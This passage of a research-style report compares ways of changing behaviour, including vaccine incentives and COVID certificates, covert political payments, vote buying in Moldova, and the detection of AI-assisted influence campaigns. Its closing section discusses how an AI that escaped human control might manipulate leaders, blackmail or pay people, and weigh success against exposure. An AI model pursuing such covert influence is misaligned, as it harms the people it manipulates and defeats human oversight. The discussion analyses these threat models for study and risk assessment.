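Nineteen American states offered a chance at a large prize instead of a small certain payment. Ohio, for example, drew a $1 million winner every week for five weeks. *Association Between Statewide COVID-19 Lottery Announcements and Vaccinations* (Dave, Friedson and colleagues, 2021) compared these states with the others before and after each announcement. It estimated a change of −0.06 first doses per 1,000 residents a day, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.30. Reaching President Biden's target for early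 July would have taken an increase of about 1.22.

The top of that interval would still be a gain of about 1 percentage point over five weeks, so the estimate is compatible with two studies in the review by Schwalbe and colleagues that put Ohio's gain at about 1% and 1.5%. In *Implementation of State Vaccine Incentive Lottery Programs and Uptake of COVID-19 Vaccinations*, Acharya and Dhakal (2021) found increases in some states but not in others.

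The odds of winning may affect how well a lottery works. In the Swedish booster trial, a 1% chance of winning $2,000 raised uptake by 8.5 percentage points in the first month and 7.2 points after 22 months, nearly as much as a guaranteed $20 did.

A German survey suggested that only very large payments would persuade more people to be vaccinated. In *Payments and freedoms*, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022) asked 782 unvaccinated people in April 2021 whether they would have the vaccine for amounts from nothing to €10,000. Most agreed without payment. The share who agreed did not rise significantly until the offer reached €3,250, and even €10,000 added only 10.4 percentage points. Since everyone would have to get the same amount, the researchers estimated that persuading 80% of German adults would cost at least €500 billion.

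On those figures, $24 should have achieved nothing in Sweden. However, the payments in the German survey were hypothetical, and people seem to be bad at predicting how they will respond to money. Campos-Mercade and colleagues asked participants in the booster trial about their intentions just after making the offers. Judging by the answers, most of the incentives would do nothing and the charity donation would put people off, but according to the records, every incentive increased uptake in the first month. Part of the reason is that money made people who already meant to get the booster more likely to follow through.

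The same caution applies to messages. In *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022) told some of their 8,998 British and American participants that a vaccine's risk of blood clots was "very low" and compared it with the risk of dying in a road accident. This raised stated willingness to be vaccinated by 6.1 points, more than any message in the trials above added to actual vaccinations.

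### COVID certificates

Restrictions have the largest estimated effects, but the evidence for them is weaker. In the summer of 2021, France, Italy and Germany announced that people would need a COVID certificate to enter places such as restaurants and bars. The certificate showed that its holder had been vaccinated, had recovered or had recently tested negative. The rules applied to whole populations, so there was no control group.

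Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes*, therefore had to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without the certificates. They used a model of how new products spread, in which some people come forward each day on their own and others come because people around them already have. The total rises towards a ceiling. For example, if 16 in every 100 people were still willing and each had a 2% chance of coming on a given day, 0.32 would come on the first day, and the daily number would shrink as the 16 ran out. The researchers took the gap between the model's projection and the real figures at the end of 2021 as the effect of the certificates.

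| Country | First doses at announcement | First doses at end of 2021 | Projection without certificates | Estimated effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |

The projection is right only if nothing else changed the trend. The Delta variant was spreading that summer and could have frightened people into getting vaccinated. As a check, the researchers compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had no certificates. The results were consistent until the end of September, after which too few countries without certificates remained.

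Oliu-Barton and colleagues also cite two other teams, who used different methods and shorter periods. Their estimates were 12.8 and 8 points for France, 6.6 and 12.1 for Italy, and 2.5 and 4.7 for Germany. It therefore seems fairly certain that the effect was sizeable in France and Italy, though it isn't clear which country had the larger one. The German effect is less certain. It became statistically significant only in late November, when Germany extended the certificates to workplaces.

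### Is a certificate an incentive or a threat?

Oliu-Barton and colleagues call certificates an incentive, and describe them as a more inclusive alternative to mandates because they stress the benefits of vaccination over punishment. Whether certificates were an incentive depends on what you compare them with. French cafés had been closed for months until May 2021, so compared with that spring, a certificate offered vaccinated people something they had lost. But unvaccinated people could sit in a café in June and needed a test to do so by late August, so the government was also threatening to take away something they already had.

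June seems the better baseline, because by then most people expected to keep going to cafés. Certificates are therefore mainly coercion under this report's definitions. On a moral baseline like Wertheimer's, they could instead count as an offer, if nobody has a right to sit indoors with strangers while possibly infectious. But vaccinated people could also be infectious and didn't need a test, which weakens this objection.

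The test made the coercion milder, because people could refuse the vaccine and still go out. That option became less attractive when France stopped paying for most unvaccinated people's tests in October. The workplace rules were much more clearly coercive, because an Italian worker without a certificate could lose their pay, which most people would consider a penalty rather than a missed reward.

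Certificates should mainly count as coercion, which means that a fairly mild threat to restrict everyday life raised vaccination more than small payments did in most of these studies. If certificates are counted as incentives instead, then incentives had both the largest effects on vaccination and some of the smallest.

Surveys give mixed results on whether people expect restrictions to persuade them to get vaccinated. In the German survey with the €10,000 offer, researchers also told half the participants that vaccination would free them from masks and tests, and found no effect on intentions. But these freedoms were minor, because a negative test already gave access to most things. In an Italian survey about boosters, *Providing freedom or financial remuneration?*, respondents rated certificates as more motivating than money.

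### Opposition to compulsion

Support for compulsory COVID-19 vaccination was already falling in Germany before there was a vaccine. Schmelz and Bowles (2021) surveyed the same 2,653 people in spring and autumn 2020 for *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated if the government enforced it fell from 44% to 28%, while willingness to have the vaccine voluntarily hardly changed. Infections rose fifteenfold between the surveys, which might have been expected to make compulsion more acceptable. Support fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions.

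Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles also argue that enforcement weakens the example people set for each other. A neighbour's choice to have the vaccine suggests she thinks it is safe, but her vaccination is much weaker evidence of that if the law requires it. In their model, willingness grows as more people get vaccinated, but it starts lower and grows more slowly under compulsion. A government that enforces vaccination early could therefore lose some people who would soon have followed their neighbours.

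*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports three surveys of the same 2,018 people, the last in May 2021. Opposition to enforced vaccination rose from 29.3% in the first survey to 42.6% in the second, then fell to 31.6% in the third. Only 16.5% opposed it every time, and three quarters of these people said in at least one survey that they were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily.

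By the summer of 2021 most willing Germans were getting vaccinated, and Schmelz and Bowles estimate that a mandate then would have changed attitudes among the rest very little overall. Their survey, like Schmelz's earlier one, measured agreement rather than compliance.

Actual mandates had mixed results. Kuznetsova, Diago-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, looked for sudden changes in the daily number of doses after new policies in eight countries. Certificates increased doses in every country where the researchers tested them, while discounts had no significant effect. When Austria announced a mandate for everyone, daily doses fell by about 3,000. But Austria was also replacing a lockdown for unvaccinated people with one for the whole population, which took away an immediate reason to get vaccinated. In Italy, a mandate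 for people over 50 temporarily increased doses.

Daily counts can also be misleading. The study's largest cash effect seems to be from Greece, which offered young people a prepaid card worth €150. Doses rose by about 12,400 on the day of the announcement, then fell by about 14,700 the next day. Doses also fell when Greece's mandate for people over 60 took effect, probably because most people who were going to comply had already done so after it was announced.

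A deadline can also matter more than a message. In *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* (2022), Patel, Fogel and colleagues studied 2,000 employees of an American health system that required staff to comply with a vaccination policy. Texts with a reserved appointment raised compliance by 4.9 percentage points over two weeks. By the fourth week, with the deadline close, the other employees had caught up.

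### Comparisons beyond COVID-19

Payments worked better than psychological appeals in the cleanest comparison of the two, which used a very dull task. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018, *Review of Economic Studies*) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 different conditions. Workers with no extra reward scored 1,521 points on average. A cent for every 100 points raised the average to 2,029, and ten cents raised it only a little further, to 2,175. The best psychological appeal, which told workers that many others had scored over 2,000, raised the average to 1,848. Even a cent for every 1,000 points, which came to less than two cents for most people, did slightly better.

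Payment worked best, but the appeal produced nearly two thirds of the effect of the one-cent rate at no extra cost per worker. Key-pressing also lacks most of what makes vaccination difficult, because nobody is afraid of it or has political views about it.

Messages often change behaviour at the lowest cost. Shlomo Benartzi and colleagues (2017, *Psychological Science*) compared the effects of various policies per dollar spent. For flu vaccination, a letter prompting employees to write down when they would get vaccinated produced about 12.8 extra vaccinations per $100. An educational campaign produced about 8.9, a $30 payment to students about 1.8, and free vaccination at work about 1.1. These figures come from separate studies of different people. The payment raised the vaccination rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the letter, so an influencer who needed as many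 vaccinations as possible might still prefer to pay.

The $30 payment cost about $56 per extra vaccination, close to the $70 for the Swedish booster. Few of the students would have had a flu vaccine without the payment, so little of the money went to people who didn't need an incentive.

The widest comparison is a review of meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of many others. Dolores Albarracín and colleagues (2024, *Nature Reviews Psychology*) ranked the factors that programmes target, mainly in health and the environment, by how much changing each one changed behaviour. Among personal factors, habits had the largest effect and knowledge had the smallest. Among social factors, making the behaviour easier to carry out had the largest effect, reminders and material incentives had smaller effects, and legal and administrative sanctions had the smallest.

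That order fits badly with the vaccination results, in which restrictions did well and free taxi rides had no effect. The categories partly explain the mismatch. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) reused the review's results to compare academic disciplines, and its literature search counted defaults as a form of access. A default that enrols people automatically has little in common with a taxi to the pharmacy, which helps only people who lack transport. Albarracin also had to correct for the many studies that tried to change several things at once.

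Sanctions also vary widely. Deterrence research suggests that a waiter who checks certificates at the door would have more effect than a law that hardly anyone enforces.

### Why there is no simple ranking

One way to compare the vaccination results is to divide each effect by the share of people who would not otherwise have acted.

| Measure | Rate without it | Effect (points) | Share of remaining people it moved |
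|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders, US pharmacy customers (booster) | 5% | 1.05 | 1% |
| Text reminder, Los Angeles | 31.9% | 2.1 | 3% |
| Cash, rural Ghana | 30.3% | 6.3 | 9% |
| $24, Sweden (first dose) | 71.6% | 4.2 | 15% |
| $20, Sweden (booster) | 32.3% | 13.0 | 19% |
| Certificate, Germany | 67.3% | 6.2 | 19% |
| Certificate, Italy | 70.4% | 9.7 | 33% |
| Certificate, France | 65.2% | 13.0 | 37% |

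The table is weak evidence for ranking restrictions above money and money above messages. It leaves out the payments that failed in Germany and northern California, as well as the American lotteries. The trials of texts and cash had random control groups, while the certificate figures depend on a projection. The certificates also had about five months to work, whereas the trials lasted weeks or a couple of months.

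The measures also differed greatly in strength. Someone who valued going out at $10 a week would have lost about $240 worth of outings under the French rules by the end of the year, ten times the first Swedish payment. A fairer comparison would be between the certificate and $240 in cash. None of these trials paid close to that much, and the only evidence on large sums comes from people's guesses about hypothetical payments.

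The results are also hard to compare because the studies differed in who was left to persuade. The text in Los Angeles went to older patients the day after their invitation, when many were keen and needed only a link. By the time of the French announcement, more than half the population had already had a dose, including most of the people who were easiest to persuade. This should have made the certificates look weaker than they were, so it can't explain why their estimated effects were so large. But it may explain some of the failures. Campos-Mercade and colleagues note that the main exceptions to the success of guaranteed payments come from trials with highly hesitant people.

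## Which route is hardest to notice, and for whom?

The Swedish payments and the French certificates were public, and people knew who was behind them. An actor who expects opposition may prefer to hide. Anyone trying to detect influence has up to four things to find out: whether someone is exerting it, who that is, what they want, and whether it has changed what people do.

Suppose a charity pays the woman in the earlier example 11 to get vaccinated, with money that the vaccine's manufacturer secretly gave it. She knows the terms, but thinks the offer was the charity's idea. A journalist who meets fifty people with the same offer can tell it is part of a campaign. A tax inspector with the charity's bank records can see the manufacturer's money. None of them can tell whether she would have got vaccinated without the payment.

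The table shows what people in these three positions can usually find out about each route. An authority here is anyone who can look at private records, such as the police, a regulator or a company that runs a platform.

| Route | Target | Outside observer | Authority with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Knows the terms, but not always who is paying or why | Learns little unless a target talks | Can often trace the payer, if the reward is money |
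| Propaganda | Sees the message, but may not know it belongs to a campaign | Can spot copied text, fake experts and accounts that act together | Can link accounts to one operator, and may find the operator's own reports |
| Coercion | Knows the demand and the penalty, and usually who is behind them | Learns little if victims are afraid to talk | Has arrest records and orders, but may itself be the coercer |
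| Implants | Knows the device is there, but perhaps not what its software does | Learns almost nothing | Could check settings and updates, if the company keeps them |

It is hard for anyone, often including the influencer, to tell whether the influence worked, because that takes a comparison with similar people it didn't reach. Asking people can give the wrong answer. *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Voter Behavior* describes a field experiment in Benin in which survey answers suggested that an intervention had affected voting as the researchers expected, but the official results showed no effect. People overstated how often they voted and how often they chose the incumbent, by an amount that was related to whether they had received the intervention.

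### Secret payers

In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, over secret funding for a Tennessee company that published political videos. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies the company as Tenet Media. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent the company about $9.7 million in less than a year, nearly 90% of the money it received. The transfers came from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, often with notes saying they were for electronics, such as $318,800 for iPhones. These are allegations, and both defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

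RT's alleged scheme combined two routes, using payments as an incentive for commentators to make videos that served as propaganda. The commentators knew that someone was paying them, but ABC News' *Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation* reports that, according to prosecutors, some had false information about where the money came from. The viewers didn't know about the Russian money. A bank could see the transfers, but not their real purpose.

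The company's videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube, so RT paid about 60 cents a view, or less if views on other platforms count. Nobody has shown that the videos changed what viewers did, and some of the commentators might have said much the same without the money.

American campaigns also pay creators, people with large online followings, to post about politics. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, posed as a consulting firm and emailed 60 political creators. It offered them up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a candidate for Congress, provided they didn't tell viewers about the payment. According to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), 21 said they were interested and five declined. Some of the 21 might have backed out before posting.

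These payments work partly because viewers don't notice them. In the Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* (2026), Saurav Ghosh, a former lawyer at the Federal Election Commission, says people are less sceptical of a paid post because it doesn't look like an advertisement. In May 2026 The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers, promoted the views of Tom Steyer, a billionaire running for governor of California. Six days later it added a note to the post. Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse* found from spending records that Steyer's campaign had paid the account $25,000. The same records listed $400,000 for a single creator. California is one of the few places in the United States where a viewer could have learned about such payments.

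### Counting bought votes

Someone who has sold a vote knows who paid and what for, but has good reasons not to admit it. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how common vote selling is without asking any one person to confess.

Suppose 1,000 people, chosen at random, see a list of four harmless campaign activities, such as a candidate putting up posters in their street. They say how many of the four they experienced, but not which. Another 1,000 see the same list plus a fifth item, being offered a gift for their vote. If the groups average 2.10 and 2.34, the extra 0.24 must come from the added item, so about 24% of people were offered a gift. Someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they received an offer, because all three could be harmless.

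*Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (Gonzalez-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey that used this method after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections. An estimated 24% of registered voters had been offered a gift or service for their vote, but only about 2% said so when asked directly.

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about one item, the estimate in the example has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way. Asking all 2,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about 2 points, but their answers would be much less honest. *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, by Kao and Lust, found that respondents in a three-country list experiment revealed their answers to individual items more than half the time. Even a perfect list experiment shows only how common the offers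 were, not who made them or whether they changed anyone's vote.

Police in Moldova learned much more about vote buying in October 2024, when the country held a presidential election and a referendum on joining the European Union. DW's *Moldovan Police explain how Russia meddled in recent polls* (2024) reports that a network linked to Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had enrolled about 138,000 Moldovans with accounts at a Russian bank. People received about €100 for a vote and could photograph their ballot to prove how they had voted. The police counted 1.4 million transactions and about $39 million. They said they had discovered important technical details only a few days before the vote, though some people doubt it took them that long.

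The scheme seems to have fallen well short of its target. According to VSquare, more than 33,000 activists each had to persuade five to ten voters, or at least 165,000 in total. Moldovan intelligence put the actual number at around 84,000. If that is right, the $39 million comes to about $460 per vote, though some of it presumably paid for other things. The pro-European side still narrowly won the referendum.

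### How covert propaganda gets exposed

A covert propagandist doesn't have to pay readers, so investigators usually look for the writers' mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of ChatGPT users in Russia who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light.

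An outside observer could have spotted all this without OpenAI's records. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the website listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The link to people in Russia came from the account records.

Two months later, a different group of Russian operators gave themselves away by using ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. They had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI thinks the centre's local employees believed it was genuine, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. In their reports, the operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist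 whose movement killed many Poles. At least one event took place, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). After Polish news coverage of it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

OpenAI rated this campaign five out of six for how far it spread, the highest rating it had given an influence operation. But the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they had played no part in but could take credit for. The operators' bosses were in the same position as the firm that can't see how hard its saleswoman works, and may have known less than OpenAI about what they were getting for their money.

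Professional editors can miss covert propaganda too. In the same announcement, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under seven invented names. But its social media comments typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of views, likes and replies.

Tadepalli treats OpenAI's reports as evidence that AI propaganda hardly works, noting that none of the five operations in the first report (2024) scored above two on the same scale. But the reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. OpenAI notes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that China's strategy for such campaigns favours Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor them. The two campaigns in that report used ChatGPT anyway, and most of their posts got little or no response.

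Suppose there are 80 careless campaigns and 20 careful ones, and investigators catch half of the careless ones but only one of the careful ones. They will publish 41 cases, and careful campaigns will make up about 2% of those cases but 20% of all campaigns. The bias could also run the other way, because a campaign that reaches millions gives more people a chance to spot something odd. Many small undetected campaigns are therefore more plausible than one enormous success that nobody has noticed.

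### An experiment on Reddit

Better evidence of what people fail to notice comes from an experiment that the researchers later disclosed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* says that they used dozens of accounts and checked the comments for harmful content before posting. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the invented commenters claimed to be a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault.

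Dataconomy (2025) reports that nobody in the forum flagged the accounts while the experiment was running. The moderators learned of it afterwards from the researchers. So although forum members had come to examine arguments, they failed to notice even that someone was trying to influence them in an organised way.

According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to someone who has changed their view. That is about one for every 13 comments. The figure doesn't show how many of those users would have changed their minds after reading other people's replies, so it can't be treated as a percentage-point effect. The researchers decided not to publish their results after the moderators and Reddit objected. Arguments that escape notice can also fail to persuade. Those hidden in Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment had almost no effect.

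### Hidden threats and hidden settings

A coercer has to let the target know about the threat but can more easily hide it from outsiders. People who misstate their preferences under social pressure (preference falsification) are unlikely to tell a survey interviewer that someone has threatened them.

Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to test whether people were exaggerating their support for Vladimir Putin. They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 percentage points of what people said when asked directly. Fear therefore probably didn't produce most of the support that ordinary polls found, unless people were also too frightened to answer the list question honestly.

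Some coercers hide their identity from the target. From the 1970s the Stasi used a method called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", in which officers secretly spread rumours about dissidents, damaged their careers and broke up their friendships. The victims often couldn't tell whether the state was behind their troubles. This can exhaust an opponent, but it is a poor way to make someone obey a specific demand, because the victim doesn't know what would make it stop.

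Anonymous accounts can now do something similar. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT for comments insulting a dissident, Li Ying, but it refused to write personal attacks. Li could see any abuse that appeared, but not who had ordered it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. OpenAI took the reports as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, which frightened victims might not have reported.

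An implant is hard to hide from the person who has it, since it involves an operation and shows up on a scan. Its effects may be much less obvious. Trials that compare patients whose stimulators are on with those whose stimulators are off, like the one on depression, work best if patients can't tell which group they are in. Even when an effect is visible, the patient may not attribute it to the implant, as with Delgado's patient who thought he was looking for his slippers.

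To check whether an implant was rewarding particular choices, someone would need its settings and update history. They would probably also have to compare many users, because a single user who had started reading a different newspaper could always find an ordinary reason for it. No one is known to have secretly used an implant this way, so nobody knows how hard it would be to detect.

### Does noticing help?

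Many proposals for dealing with AI propaganda require a label saying that AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, later published in *PNAS Nexus*) tested such labels with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One third, chosen at random, were told that an expert AI model had written the message, another third were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

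The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the effect by 1.04 points, which could also be chance. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so the label's small effect wasn't due to people missing it. Among older participants, the messages raised support by about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

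Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong views, and their label described the AI as an expert. A warning on a message about abortion or immigration might have a different effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of such experiments, cites one in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human label. But people can rate an argument as weak and still be persuaded by it, so the measured change in support is better evidence.

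Disclosure often fails to weaken nudges too. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in forms about their end-of-life care with one option already selected. Telling them about the default did not significantly reduce its effect. Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016) moved healthy snacks next to the till in a few Dutch railway station shops, and their sales rose whether or not a sign explained the purpose. People may not mind a nudge towards something they want anyway, so these results are weak evidence about nudges that work against them.

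Disclosing a payment can even backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A creator who adds "paid for by the campaign" to a post may likewise feel free to praise the candidate more strongly.

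A label naming the author leaves out what the influencer wants and how far they will go to get it. As described earlier, a chatbot became less persuasive when people saw its instructions, including one to hide its goal. This suggests that evidence of deceit matters more than knowing that a machine wrote the words. Exposure can also work by affecting the influencer instead of the target, as when OpenAI banned the Russian accounts regardless of what readers thought of their posts.

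### Are incentives the least detectable route?

A well-designed incentive may be the hardest route to notice, because each person sees only an attractive offer. Someone who likes an offer has little reason to investigate it and may lose the money by talking about it, whereas a victim of coercion wants the threat to stop. Offers can also differ from person to person, as ride-hailing bonuses do, so that no target sees the overall pattern. And paying people to post about politics is common enough that a single offer doesn't stand out. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) reports that political organisations approached more than a quarter of American creators during the 2024 election campaign.

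But an incentive can't work unless the target knows the terms, whereas Reddit users could be persuaded without knowing that a campaign existed. A large incentive scheme therefore stays secret only if many people keep quiet. Suppose each person who hears of an offer has a one-in-1,000 chance of telling a reporter or the police, independently of the others. The chance that nobody talks is then 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. With the 138,000 account holders in Moldova, even a 50% chance of secrecy would require each person's chance of talking to be below about one in 200,000.

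Vote buying in Moldova was exposed in several ways. The buyers recruited and paid an undercover reporter, according to ZdG's *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În slujba Moscovei”, condamnați*. The bank transfers then gave the police a record of who had received money, whereas few propaganda campaigns leave a list of everyone they reached. *O femeie din Telenești va merge la închisoare* (Frunze, 2026) reports that the authorities had penalised more than 6,000 people for electoral corruption and that criminal files named over 140,000.

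A leak doesn't always reveal the payer, though. In March 2026 a group called Democracy Unmuted offered creators $1,500 for a post attacking Kat Abughazaleh, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Illinois. One creator's offer reached reporters, but two days before the primary nobody had established who was funding the group, according to Crooks and Liars' *Dark Money Group Offers Influencers $1500 To Post Against Progressive* (2026). The group had only a two-week-old website with no contact details.

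Covert persuasion is harder for the target to notice than an incentive, because the target has to be told about an offer. An authority with bank records can probably trace payments more easily than any other route. The claim that incentives are the least detectable route is more convincing when the reward is attention. A platform that changes its ranking to favour certain posts makes no offer and transfers no money. Each user sees only that some posts get more likes than others, and will probably assume that people enjoy those posts more. An authority would need the platform's ranking records to detect the change.

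## Which route would a very capable AI, or someone using one, choose?

The choice of route depends on what an influencer can supply, as well as on how hard the route is to notice. Incentives require money, or something else people want, for as long as the behaviour has to last. Propaganda and persuasion need access to people's attention. Coercion needs people or machines that can find and punish those who refuse. Implants need surgeons, a device that works, and patients who want it or can't refuse.

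Four kinds of influencer start with very different supplies of these things.

| Influencer | Already has | Lacks | What better AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | Money, and often a product that millions of people use | Power to punish anyone but its own staff, suppliers and customers | It could check work cheaply and fit each offer to each person |
| State | Taxes, police, courts and often broadcasters | Reliable knowledge of what people think, and certainty that its enforcers will obey | It would need fewer watchers, and perhaps fewer enforcers |
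| Small covert group | A few committed members | Money, staff and an audience | A handful of people could run thousands of conversations |
| AI system acting for itself | Speed, and the ability to run many copies | A body, legal standing and money of its own | It could earn more and persuade better without human help |

AI can do the covert group's writing, but the group still has trouble getting people to read it. When fewer than 2% of people reply to a campaign's text messages, even a better chatbot can converse with only a few of them. A company with a popular app already has an audience. AI helps a state most with coercion, where cameras and software replace human watchers. None of the four has much reason to choose implants, since they would still require surgery.

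The fourth influencer is hypothetical, but much has been written about it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why an AI that had escaped human control would have to influence people. Until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, it would need humans to carry out physical tasks, and human industry to supply its electricity and hardware.

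### Persuading the right people

Much of this literature puts persuasion first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could each give an AI an overwhelming advantage. One was social manipulation, which would let it recruit supporters and talk governments into a course of action. Another was economic productivity, which would let it use incentives, because wealth buys influence and services.

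Bengio and colleagues compare a highly persuasive AI to an intelligent adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests. They point out that in a strict hierarchy an AI would only have to influence the leaders, who could then direct everyone below them. They also mention blackmail, paying people or companies to do tasks, and buying influence with stolen cryptocurrency.

Some AI researchers sort such methods into soft power, which works through appeal and prestige, and hard power, which works through violence and threats. AI companions and AI-run media campaigns would be soft power, and deception could help with either kind. Payment doesn't clearly fit either category. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined "soft power", counted both payments and threats as hard power. Grouping them together hides the difference between an offer people can safely refuse and one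 they can't.

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than the best humans. Lenin and Napoleon gained control of whole countries with ordinary human abilities, so an AI could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay also predicts that the heads of AI companies would be especially easy to win over, because they tend to believe that AI will turn out well. This fits the evidence that persuasion works best on people who are already close to acting.

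Backing several people also creates more opportunities to get caught. Suppose an AI approaches powerful people one after another, and each approach has a 1% chance of success. After 100 approaches, the chance of at least one success is 63%. But if each failure also has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of succeeding before exposure is only about 17%. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Bengio and colleagues note that trying to persuade someone who resists could reveal part of the plan.

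The essay also describes a friend's objection that power is something like an efficient market. Software stays broken until someone repairs it, but people adapt when they see a new trick, and rivals move in wherever there is power to gain. The essay argues that this market has failed during crises, when revolutionaries have taken over states and kept them. But these are a few successes picked from history, and the essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail.

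One reader commented that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for influence and power would be spread more evenly. Another replied that the owners of the most expensive machines might end up with nearly all the power. American general elections, where the two sides' campaigns largely cancel out, give the first view some support. But the second view would be right if one company or government controlled the best AI systems or the main communication channels.

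Another doubt was that AI might overtake people in mathematics long before it overtook them in persuasion, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time. AI has already overtaken elite debaters in written conversation, mostly through speed. That is still far from making a head of government act against their own interests, which no experiment has tested.

### Losing influence without being deceived

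AI could also change what people do without anybody planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people's participation. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

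If AI did this work better and more cheaply, companies would replace their staff, and governments their officials and soldiers, to keep up with rivals. Each decision would make sense to whoever made it. But people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that none of this requires a deliberate scheme or an attempt by AI systems to seize power.

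In this account, incentives steer people without anyone directing them, and people could see what was happening and still not stop it. Suppose each of 1,000 companies gains 10 by replacing its workers, but each replacement costs every company 0.02 because the dismissed workers buy less. If all the companies do this, each gains 10 but loses 20. A company that held back alone would still lose nearly 20 and gain nothing, so it replaces its workers too.

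In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out politics. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any from people who notice, organise and fight back. He thinks that expecting very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. His examples from the history of technology, which he acknowledges are only analogies, show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a state with automated security forces would have less to fear from protests.

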